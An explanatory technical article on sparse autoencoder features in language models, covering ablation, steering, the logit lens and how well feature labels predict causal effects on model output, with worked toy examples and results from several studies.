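# Do single sparse autoencoder features matter to a language model's output as much as they appear to?

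## What a sparse autoencoder feature is, and what it means for one to matter

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few parts, called features, taken from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Many features have a recognisable theme. One is active on text in Arabic script, for example, and another on bugs in computer code. Researchers use features to describe what a language model represents at some point in a text. They also delete a feature or turn it up to change what the model does, which makes sense only if the feature's theme is a fair guide to its effect.

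Single neurons are often hard to describe. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, academic citations, web requests and English dialogue. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own direction, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover those directions.

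### The residual stream and the dictionary

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. This vector is called the residual stream, and it has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum to give probabilities for the next token.

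For a residual-stream vector $x$, the standard sparse autoencoder, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set it out, has two steps:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The encoder, on the left, computes one number $f_i$ for each feature, called its activation. ReLU replaces any negative value with zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each activation by that feature's decoder direction $d_i$ and adds the results to a constant vector $b$. Training adjusts the weights to minimise $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$. The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes activations to zero. Gao and colleagues drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations at each token, a rule they call TopK.

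The reconstruction is never perfect. The difference $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the SAE error, and it can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, leaving up to 35% in the error.

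A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take a residual stream of only two numbers, $x = (3.0,\ 1.6)$, and a dictionary of three features, A, B and C, with $b = 0$. The encoder multiplies $x$ by the rows $(1,\ -0.75)$, $(0,\ 1.25)$ and $(-0.8,\ 0.6)$ and adds a bias of $-0.2$ each time. The results are 1.6 for A, 1.8 for B and $-1.64$ for C, which ReLU sets to zero. Let the decoder directions be $(1,\ 0)$ for A, $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ for B and $(-0.8,\ 0.6)$ for C, each of length one. Then

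$$\hat{x} = 1.6\,(1,\ 0) + 1.8\,(0.6,\ 0.8) = (2.68,\ 1.44), \qquad e = (0.32,\ 0.16).$$

Two of the three features account for most of the vector, and a remainder belongs to none of them.

### Four questions about one feature

A feature has encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and a decoder direction, which determines what it then adds to the residual stream. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) therefore treats a feature as the pair of these. A feature can show a clear pattern in its encoder weights and none in its decoder direction, or the reverse.

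So "what is this feature?" comes apart into four questions:

- What activates it? Researchers collect the texts on which $f_i$ is highest and look for what they have in common.
- What does its decoder direction appear to promote? They multiply $d_i$ by the model's output matrix, a shortcut known as the logit lens, and list the tokens with the highest scores.
- What changes when someone removes it and the rest of the model runs on?
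- What changes when someone amplifies it?

Researchers can collect texts and list tokens without changing the model, but removing or amplifying a feature is an experiment on it. Most published work starts with the texts and ends with an experiment. As *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) puts it, "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional."

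A feature may respond to a pattern in the text without affecting the model's output, because a sparse autoencoder is normally trained only on the model's activations, with no information about what later layers do with them. Bricken and colleagues point out that a feature could in principle capture structure in the training text that is irrelevant to the network's function. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on typing errors in English prose. They noted that this showed only that the feature responded to bugs, and that any claim about the model's behaviour needed a different experiment.

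One question is whether the texts that activate a feature, and the tokens it seems to promote, predict what happens when someone removes or amplifies it. Another is whether the effect of changing one feature alone measures how much that feature contributes to the output. Even a perfectly clean experiment could mismeasure that contribution. For example, if two features carry the same information, deleting either one may change little, even though the model needs one of them.

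### Deleting and amplifying

The usual interventions all add a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream, but they differ in the multiple. The last column shows each one applied to feature B in the toy case, where $x$ started at $(3.0,\ 1.6)$.

| Intervention | What it does | Edit to $x$ | Result for feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | sets the activation to zero | $-f_i\,d_i$ | $(1.92,\ 0.16)$ |
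| Mean-ablation | sets the activation to an average $m_i$ | $(m_i - f_i)\,d_i$ | $(2.10,\ 0.40)$ with $m_i = 0.3$ |
| Steering | adds a chosen amount $s$ of the direction | $+s\,d_i$ | $(5.40,\ 4.80)$ with $s = 4$ |

A common variant of steering is clamping, which fixes a feature's activation at a value $c$ regardless of the text, so the edit is $(c - f_i)\,d_i$. Templeton and colleagues clamped features to multiples of the highest activation they had seen.

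In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean-ablation slightly more principled than zero-ablation because zero has no special meaning for a network's internal activity. This is a good argument for neurons and attention heads, but a weaker one for sparse features, which are usually zero, meaning that the feature is absent. The two methods are also nearly the same if the mean is taken over general text. For example, a feature that is active on one token in a thousand, at a typical strength of 5, has a mean of 0.005. The methods differ more when the mean is taken over prompts for one task, on which the feature may be active most of the time. Mean-ablation then removes only what varies between prompts.

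Some critics object to applying mean-ablation to many units at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* sets everything outside a proposed circuit to its dataset mean, a standard test of whether the circuit suffices.

 

The 2026 paper then checks how close the output stays to the full model's. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also relies on mean-ablation, and reports the objections that averages can push the model into states that don't occur in normal use, can affect performance unpredictably, and erase variation the model may depend on.

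Experimenters also have to choose where in the text to intervene. Bricken and colleagues set a feature to zero throughout a passage. Guo and colleagues ablate at every position after the first but steer only at the last position. Deleting a feature at earlier tokens can change the prediction at the final token even if the feature is inactive there, because later layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones.

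### What to compare with

Every such experiment needs an unaltered run for comparison, and there are two options. The first is to run the original model. The experimenter then subtracts $f_i\,d_i$ from $x$ itself, which leaves the SAE error in place, so the removed feature is the only difference between the runs. Guo and colleagues do this, as do Liu and Deng. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does the same with sets of features, subtracting the sum of their contributions.

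The other candidate is the reconstruction. The experimenter replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$, runs the model, and then runs it again on $\hat{x}$ without the feature. Both runs lack whatever the sparse autoencoder failed to capture, which can make the model much worse. When Gao and colleagues substituted the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder into GPT-4, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A feature may affect this weakened model differently from the original. This problem matters less in toy experiments such as those of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which compares the decoded output with and without one feature, because the decoded output is the object of study.

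In the toy case, deleting feature B moves the full vector from $(3.0,\ 1.6)$ to $(1.92,\ 0.16)$, and the reconstruction from $(2.68,\ 1.44)$ to $(1.60,\ 0)$. The edit is the same in both cases, but because later layers are not linear, its effect can depend on the starting point. Comparing the intact model with the edited reconstruction is misleading because it also attributes the reconstruction error to the feature, and in a large model that error can easily outweigh any single feature.

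Keeping the error also has a drawback, because the error can preserve part of a deleted feature. The toy vector is exactly 1.8 units of A's direction plus 2.0 units of B's, but the encoder gave B an activation of only 1.8, so zero-ablation leaves 0.2 units of B's direction behind. Templeton and colleagues report that the sparsity penalty regularly causes this kind of underestimate, known as shrinkage. If deleting a feature has little effect, the feature may hardly matter, or part of what it represents may have survived in the error. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) makes this issue visible by treating the errors as separate parts of its circuits, then testing how well the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour with and without them.

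### How to measure the effect

The simplest measure is the change in one token's logit. It suits transformers because each component adds to the residual stream and so, roughly, to the logits. But adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a deletion that lowered every logit by 2 would appear to have a large effect when it had none. Gao and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the median change across the vocabulary. Heimersheim and Nanda favour the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer, which also cancels any common shift, though it can rise just because the intervention lowered the wrong answer's logit more than the right one's.

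The change in log-probability reflects a token's score relative to the scores of all other tokens, and it levels off once the token is nearly certain. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution $P$ before the intervention with the distribution $Q$ after it, as $\sum_t P(t)\log\big(P(t)/Q(t)\big)$ over all tokens $t$. It is sensitive to any change in the distribution, including changes irrelevant to the behaviour under study. Task accuracy changes only when the model's answer switches between right and wrong.

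Suppose deleting a feature lowers one token's logit by 2 and leaves every other logit unchanged. If the token had probability $p$ before the deletion, the KL divergence is $2p + \ln(1 - p + p\,e^{-2})$. The table gives this divergence, in nats, for three values of $p$.

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in logit | Change in log-probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14% | −2 | −1.99 | 0.01 |
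| 50% | 12% | −2 | −1.43 | 0.43 |
| 99% | 93% | −2 | −0.06 | 0.04 |

At a token probability of 1%, the deletion looks severe by logit and log-probability but tiny by KL divergence. At 99%, it looks severe only by logit. The model's top answer can change only in the 50% case, and only if another token had a probability above about 7% before the deletion. Readers can therefore infer little about the output from a two-logit drop unless they know how likely the token was.

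In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted features that respond to a single token and measured that token's logit. With one family of sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, the logit fell significantly more than it did for matched control features at 31 of 32 layers. Yet for about 98% of the features, the token's rank among all tokens at most doubled. Cho and colleagues take the stable ranks as a sign that other features compensate. Part of the contrast may instead come from how the two effects were measured. A token that slips from 20th to 40th place still counts as recovered, and the ranks come from a logit-lens reading at the layer of the deletion, while the logits come from the end of the model.

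The choice of measure can also change which parts of a model seem to matter. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes experiments that overwrite GPT-2 XL's internal activity with activity from another prompt. The last token of a sentence's subject stood out much more when the effect was measured by probability than by logit difference.

A feature's measured importance depends as much on which positions are averaged as on the formula. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand and deleting it lowers log-probability there by 0.5, the average drop over all text is 0.0005. Cho and colleagues average only over positions where the feature is active, so their figure measures how much the feature matters when it is present, not the average drop over all text.

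### How early work labelled features

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer and decomposed the activity of its 512 neurons instead of the residual stream. They labelled features mainly from the texts that activated them. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activated their "Arabic script" feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. They then supported the labels with experiments. Deleting the Arabic feature made Arabic tokens less likely, and text sampled with a feature pinned at a high value matched that feature's label.

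They acknowledged that they had picked these closely studied features because they were easy to analyse. To test a broader sample, one of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which, and rated the features far more interpretable than the neurons. The scores were based on the texts that activated each feature or neuron and on its output weights, not on the effect of deleting it.

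Agreement was also more likely in the one-layer model, because only linear maps and a normalisation step lie between its features and its logits. A feature's direction therefore nearly determines its effect, and a larger activation means a larger effect. Bricken and colleagues wrote that, for deeper models, the claim about larger activations rests on "conjectures and heuristic arguments".

Templeton and colleagues applied the practice to Claude 3 Sonnet, where half the network comes after the features. They proposed labels from the texts with the highest activations and had Claude 3 Opus rate from 0 to 3 how well each label fitted about a thousand activations. Then they clamped features and read the output. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They called such results compelling evidence that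 their labels matched how the model uses the features. The results show that a feature's direction can produce behaviour related to its label. They are weaker evidence about what the feature contributes at its ordinary strength, because no text in the data had activated it anywhere near that strongly.

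## Reading a feature's effect from the model's weights

The logit lens is the way to guess what a feature does that takes the least computation, since it needs only one matrix multiplication and no text. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 to show what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Researchers now also apply it to single features, and Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists the resulting tokens next to the texts that activate each feature.

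### The formula and what it leaves out

For a feature with decoder direction $d_i$, the lens gives one score per token in the vocabulary:

$$\ell_i = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(d_i), \qquad \mathrm{Norm}(v) = g \odot \frac{v}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, with a row for each token, and Norm is the rescaling that the model applies after its last layer. Gemma and Llama models use the version shown, where $n$ is the number of entries in the vector and $g$ is a learned set of weights. GPT-2 also subtracts the mean.

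In a real run the model divides by the size of the whole final vector, which contains the contributions of every active feature and every later layer. The lens divides by the size of $d_i$ alone. The difference multiplies all of a feature's scores by the same factor, so the order of the tokens survives but the scores are not logits. To get logits, one needs the feature's activation $f_i$ and the root-mean-square $r$ of the final vector on a particular text. The feature's direct effect on token $t$, whose row in the output matrix is $u_t$, is then

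$$f_i\;\frac{u_t \cdot (g \odot d_i)}{r}.$$

This expression has no term for what later layers do. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3, and each unit directly adds 0.5 to the logit of "Paris", for a total of 1.5. The later layers also read the residual stream, and what they add to it depends on whether the feature is present. If their response lowers the logit of "Paris" by 1.2, the feature's total effect is $1.5 - 1.2 = 0.3$. Deleting the feature would then lower the logit by only 0.3, a fifth of the direct effect. If the later layers had subtracted 1.8, deleting the feature would have raised the logit. A feature with no direct effect on "Paris" could also have a large total effect, if a later layer responds to it by raising that token's logit.

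Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, write out the general case. For small changes, the final vector responds to a change in the residual stream $x$ as

$$\frac{\partial x_{\text{final}}}{\partial x} = \prod_k (I + J_k) = I + \sum_k J_k + \cdots$$

where $k$ runs over the later attention and feed-forward blocks, and the matrix $J_k$ describes how block $k$'s output changes when its input does. The identity matrix $I$ carries $d_i$ to the end unchanged, which gives the direct effect. Each $J_k$ is one block's response, and the remaining terms are responses to earlier responses. The logit lens keeps only $I$.

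It also covers only the position where the feature is active, although attention can carry the feature's influence to later positions. *U-Space* (2026) uses a newer lens that replaces the identity with an average Jacobian, which includes effects on both current and later positions.

Lee and colleagues measured how much the omission matters. They clamped randomly sampled features on 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking. They then counted how many of these tokens were also in the ordinary lens's top 25, and how many were in the top 25 of a version that keeps the $J_k$ terms.

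| Model | Overlap, logit lens | Overlap, with later layers' responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% |

The ordinary lens found an average of 1.5 to 3 of the 25 tokens, or 6% to 12%. This is far better than chance, which would give about 0.05% with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but still a poor prediction. Including later layers helped in every model, especially for features in early layers, which have more layers after them. The confidence intervals overlap in the two largest models.

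The test can underrate both lenses. It ranks tokens by their average change in percentile, and a token that rises from 50th place to first among 50,000 moves by only a tenth of a percentage point. Changes near the top of the ranking, which matter most for what the model writes, therefore barely affect the result. The formula above also holds only for small changes, and clamping a feature can make a large change.

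### From lists of tokens to descriptions

Bricken and colleagues had already examined output weights in their one-layer model, where no later layer could interfere. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, applied the method to a deeper network, using features from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and leaving out the normalisation. For most features, the scores formed a bell curve with a few outliers at the top that often shared a theme. The scores of other features were distributed unusually. Some of these features singled out closing brackets or quotation marks. Others, which Bloom and Lin call partition features, raised about half the vocabulary slightly and lowered the rest, depending on whether a token began with a space or a capital letter.

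A list of a feature's ten top tokens can make its effect look narrower than it is. One feature appeared to promote pairs of capital letters after a space, but its full set of scores was higher for capitalised tokens in general. Another scored high on a test for common boys' names and low on girls' names, but its top tokens included titles such as "Mr", and it was often active on punctuation following "he" or "his". Bloom and Lin warn that a feature's direct contribution to the logits is not its whole effect, and they list how misleading the direct effect might be as an open question.

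Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, asked whether lens tokens describe a feature's effect better than the usual label does. They had GPT-4o mini write three descriptions of each feature: one from the texts that most activate it, one from its 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens under the lens, and one from the tokens whose logits changed most when they clamped the feature at a high value.

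Each description then went through two tests. In the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first set activated the feature more on average. In the output test, a judge model saw three sets of text, one generated with the feature amplified and two with other random features amplified, and had to pick the set that fitted the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

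Descriptions from activating texts generally did better on tests of a feature's inputs, and those from output tokens on tests of its outputs. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall. For residual-stream features in Gemma-2-2B, the judge picked the right text 49.2% of the time with the usual labels and 56.5% with the lens descriptions. So the lens carries information about effects that the activating texts lack, but the judge was still wrong more than 40% of the time. The lens descriptions were also worse in early layers, as expected if later layers alter what a feature contributes.

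Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma features. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the lens description was a broader version of the other, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature is active mainly on text about business competition but promotes words about war, which fits phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The descriptions had no clear relation for the remaining 13%. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so agreement may well be lower among features in general.

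In an earlier study, *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared the logit lens and sparse autoencoders as tools for editing a model. They tried to make four language models mention ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and yoga, in reply to open-ended prompts. With a sparse autoencoder, they amplified a feature whose catalogue label matched the topic. With the logit lens, they converted the model's internal vector into token scores, raised the score of the topic's token, and turned the scores back into a vector with an approximate inverse of the output matrix. They counted an edit as successful if the topic appeared in the model's reply.

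The lens edits generally worked more often than feature edits of the same size and damaged the text less at a given success rate. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than either. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the features' poor results mainly to bad labels. For example, a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes also represented beans, so it only sometimes produced the word "coffee".

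That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the comparison itself favoured the lens. A lens edit raises one token's logit by construction, and the researchers then checked whether that word appeared. They also replaced the model's internal vector with an edited reconstruction, so both methods lost information before the edit had any effect. That loss can't explain the whole gap, because in Gemma-2-2B the lens's reconstruction was worse than the sparse autoencoder's, with a relative error of 0.52 against 0.38.

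The feature edits and lens edits for the same topic pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, even when both succeeded. The features may have produced the word largely through later layers, an effect the lens would not capture. But the measured directions include reconstruction error, which would also make them look less alike.

### Which features have readable tokens

Liu and Deng asked how many features have a clear theme in their weights, and in which layers. They used the lens for the output side and a corresponding method for the input side. The input method multiplies the feature's encoder weights by the embedding matrix, which holds the vector each token contributes at the start of the network. The tokens that score highest are the ones most likely to activate the feature, if we ignore everything the earlier layers do.

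They call a feature semantic if its scores pass three tests:

- The ten top tokens are spelled alike, as with "http", "HTTP" and "https".
- The embeddings of those ten tokens point in similar directions.
- The scores of the top 100 tokens have low entropy, meaning that a few tokens stand far above the rest.

The cut-off for each output-side test is the median feature's score at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, and the same cut-offs apply at every layer. By this definition, 24.0% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B are semantic on average. The share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the early layers are semantic on the output side, but more than 50% of features in the last layer are. On the input side, Llama has many semantic features at the start and almost none after the first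 third of the network.

Gemma uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, while Llama uses separate matrices. In Gemma, a feature that recognises the word "cat" in the input can therefore also appear to promote "cat" in the output. The high share of readable features in Gemma's first layers may be due more to this shared matrix than to early features that predict the next word.

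The percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs. Moving all three from the 25th percentile to the 75th cuts Gemma-2-9B's average from 50.5% to 10.0%, but the pattern across depth stays almost the same. Liu and Deng also asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct whether the top five tokens of a feature shared one meaning, without giving it the feature's scores. Its answers largely matched their classification, though on the output side it also labelled 8 to 14% of the features that had failed all three tests as having a shared meaning.

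A feature can also fail the tests and still have a clear direct effect on the output. Bloom and Lin's partition features, for example, shift thousands of tokens slightly, so their top ten tokens may not resemble each other and no token stands out. "Semantic" here means having a narrow, recognisable list of tokens, which is stricter than affecting the output in an understandable way.

### Do the readable features do what the lens predicts?

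Liu and Deng tested the lens by deleting features and running the rest of the model. They drew 100 semantic features from each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight layers in Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they took the text in Neuronpedia that activates it most strongly and cut it off where the activation peaks. They then set the feature to zero and measured the change in the next-token logit of its top token under the lens. For comparison, they deleted a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length, and measured the change in the same token's logit.

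The semantic feature changed the token's logit more than its partner did in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits, compared with roughly 0.02 to 0.13 for its partner. The table shows results for six of the sixteen layers, with KL divergence in nats.

| Layer | Pairs | Logit change, semantic | Logit change, partner | KL, semantic | KL, partner |
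|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 5 | 89 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 0.036 | 0.0001 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 93 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.023 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 40 | 83 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 0.378 | 0.0005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | 92 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 0.068 | 0.0035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 22 | 65 | 2.93 | 0.09 | 0.307 | 0.0032 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 30 | 51 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 0.123 | 0.0017 |

This is good evidence that later layers do not usually cancel a strong direct effect. If they did, as in the "Paris" example, the semantic features would have looked much like their partners.

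The experiment is much weaker as a test of whether readable features matter more than others. Liu and Deng compared the two features on the token that the semantic feature promotes most according to the lens, and the partner had no particular connection to that token. Almost any feature would have the larger effect in such a comparison. The results also use the absolute size of the change, so a deletion that raised the token's logit would count as a success. And they don't compare the measured change with the direct effect that the weights imply, which would show how much later layers add or take away. A feature with a direct effect of 1.5 and a total effect of only 0.3 would still score far above a partner at 0.04.

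The gap between semantic features and their partners is not just a result of choosing a favourable token, because it also appears in KL divergence, which covers the whole vocabulary. In Llama, the median KL divergence after deleting a semantic feature was about 20 to 120 times the median after deleting its partner. In Gemma, it was over 100 times.

The KL figures are not corrected for the choice of text. Deleting a feature removes $f_i\,d_i$, and Liu and Deng matched the pairs on the length of $d_i$ but not on the activation $f_i$. The semantic feature was at its highest recorded activation, while its partner was measured on a text chosen for another feature, so deleting the semantic feature was probably a much larger edit. For small edits, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the edit's size. By that rule, semantic features would need to be only about 4 to 11 times as active as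 their partners in Llama, and about 11 to 28 times in Gemma, for activation alone to account for the gap.

Even at maximum activation, the median effects on the whole distribution were moderate, between 0.016 and 0.38 nats. At layer 30 of Llama, deleting the feature lowered the logit of the lens's token by a median of 4.6 and changed the whole distribution by a median of 0.12 nats. If no other logit changed, these figures would imply that the token had a probability of about 3% before the deletion. So in many of these texts, the feature may have been strongly raising the logit of a token that the model was still unlikely to produce.

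A fairer comparison would match pairs on the length of $f_i\,d_i$ and use texts on which the semantic feature has an ordinary activation. It would also need partners for more of the features, since Liu and Deng found one for only 51 of the 100 at layer 30 of Llama.

### Features that route attention

Some features may affect the output mainly by changing which positions later layers draw information from. An attention head computes a query and a key at each position, and the match between one position's query and another's key determines how much the head draws from the second position. A feature that alters a query or a key can therefore change what information reaches the final prediction without itself promoting any recognisable token.

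Suppose a feature is active on a surname and makes the key at that position match later queries well. When the name is due to appear again, an attention head copies it from that position. Deleting the feature could stop the model from repeating the name fifty tokens later, even though the lens would show only unrelated fragments.

Liu and Deng looked for such features in the weights too. They multiplied each decoder direction, after normalisation, by the next layer's query and key matrices to get vectors $q_i$ and $k_i$ for every head. The score of feature $i$ as a query against feature $j$ as a key is

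$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the two vectors. A softmax over all $j$ turns the scores into simulated attention. If more than 95% of a feature's simulated attention goes to ten other features in at least one head, they call it a query specialist. If a feature receives more than 25% on average from the ten queries that favour it most, they call it a key hub.

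On average across layers, 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B are query specialists, while 6% and 1% are key hubs. These shares are rough because the simulation makes every feature in the dictionary compete at once, whereas a real text activates only a small fraction of them. A feature can be both semantic and specialised for attention, but in most layers of both Gemma models, semantic features had weaker query and key scores than other features. In the early layers of Llama, features that recognise input tokens tended to have stronger query and key scores.

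Removing these features changed attention as predicted from the weights. When Liu and Deng removed a query specialist, the relevant head's attention pattern shifted by a median of 0.01 to 0.25 nats, compared with less than 0.002 when they removed a partner feature. The specialist had the larger effect in at least 93% of pairs at every layer. Removing a key hub changed the attention it received from later positions by about 0.001 on average, usually more than ten times the change from removing its partner.

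The design has the same weaknesses as the test on tokens: Liu and Deng used texts that activated the chosen feature as strongly as possible, matched the partners on length alone, and had already used the weights to pick the head. They also measured attention here rather than the model's predictions. A head can shift its attention without changing the next token, for example if the positions it attends to before and after the deletion hold similar information.

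## Deleting one feature at a time in language models

Liu and Deng picked features for their readable weights and deleted them on texts where they were as active as possible. Deleting features at the strengths they reach in ordinary text comes closer to measuring what they usually contribute.

### How much of the output one deletion changes

Gao and colleagues made an early attempt at this in 2024, using features from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They deleted the features at a token one by one and recorded how every logit changed over 16 positions from that token onwards. After they subtracted the median change at each position, every deletion gave a list of changes $\delta_j$ with $16V$ entries, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. They then calculated what share of the entries the deletion effectively changed:

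$$S = \frac{1}{16V}\cdot\frac{\big(\sum_j |\delta_j|\big)^2}{\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

If a deletion changes $m$ entries equally and leaves the rest unchanged, $S$ is $m/16V$. If the $m$ changes are unequal, $S$ is lower. For example, with four entries in total and changes of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the second fraction is $16/10 = 1.6$, so $S$ is $1.6/4 = 40\%$.

Deleting a feature gave $S$ values of 10 to 14%. Deleting one of the 768 numbers in the residual stream gave 60%, close to the 64% expected from random changes. Deleting a feature therefore has a much more concentrated effect than deleting an arbitrary piece of the model's state. The effect is still broad in absolute terms, since 10% of GPT-2's vocabulary is about 5,000 tokens. $S$ also doesn't measure the size of the changes, so it would be the same if every change were a thousand times smaller.

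### Features for a single word

Cho and colleagues directly measured the size of the effect of deleting single-token features, for which it is clear which token to look at. Each of these features responds to one word and its variants, such as "triangle", "triangles" and "Triangular". If deleting any feature has a predictable effect, deleting one of these should.

They found single-token features in two ways. To count them, they looked at the 20 tokens that activate each feature most. A feature qualified if the second-highest activation was at least 30% below the highest, at least 60% of the 20 tokens were the same word, and that word was complete. The test found 364 single-token features in GPT-2 Small, 91% of them in the first layer. It found almost none in LlamaScope, a published collection of sparse autoencoders for Llama models, because LlamaScope's developers had converted the autoencoders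 to a different activation rule after training, which altered the activations.

For the deletion experiments, Cho and colleagues therefore compared each decoder direction with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, without using activations. They took the closest token as the feature's target. They kept a feature if its cosine similarity with that token was above 0.2 and its lead over the second-closest token was in the top 1% for its layer.

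They ran each model on 4,096 passages of 128 tokens of web text, subtracted the feature wherever it was active, and left the SAE error in place. If $P_i$ is the set of positions where feature $i$ is active and $z_p(t_i)$ is the logit of its target token at position $p$, the effect is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p\in P_i}\Big[z_p^{\text{deleted}}(t_i) - z_p^{\text{intact}}(t_i)\Big].$$

The model uses the logits at each position to predict the next token. A feature for "Manhattan" is active at the word "Manhattan", so $\Delta_i$ measures how much the deletion weakens the model's prediction that a second "Manhattan" will come next. The model rarely uses the word to predict its own repetition, so a feature that matters a great deal for predicting "skyline" or "Project" could have a $\Delta_i$ near zero.

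The selection method also makes some drop in the token's logit likely before any feature is deleted. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed and score tokens, so a feature whose decoder direction is close to a token's embedding directly raises that token's logit. Deleting the feature should lower the logit unless later layers counteract the effect.

As controls, Cho and colleagues deleted random features from the same autoencoder, choosing ones whose average activation, when active, was within a factor of two of the single-token feature's. They measured the same token's logit at the same positions. Activation strength does not seem to explain the results, because even the quarter of single-token features with the weakest activations had larger effects than their controls. But the matching did not ensure that the controls were active at the positions tested, and deleting an inactive feature changes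 nothing. In two of the seven pairings of model and autoencoder family, the median effect of deleting a control was zero to five decimal places, so it is plausible that many controls were inactive.

A second set of controls had decoder directions about as close to the target token as those of the single-token features. Cho and colleagues found 315 such controls in five layers of Gemma-2-2B, and their median effect was again almost exactly zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found no such matches in the four layers they examined, so they used the closest available features that did not qualify as single-token. At layer 1, deleting these lowered the logit by an average of 1.32, more than two-thirds of the 1.91 average drop for the single-token features.

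### Significance and size

Cho and colleagues tested all 208 layers of seven pairings. In 178 of them, deleting single-token features lowered the target's logit significantly more than deleting the controls did, after a correction for the number of tests. In the table below, BatchTopK is a version of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, and GemmaScope is a published collection of autoencoders for Gemma models.

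| Model | Autoencoders | Layers with a significant drop | Median logit change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 |

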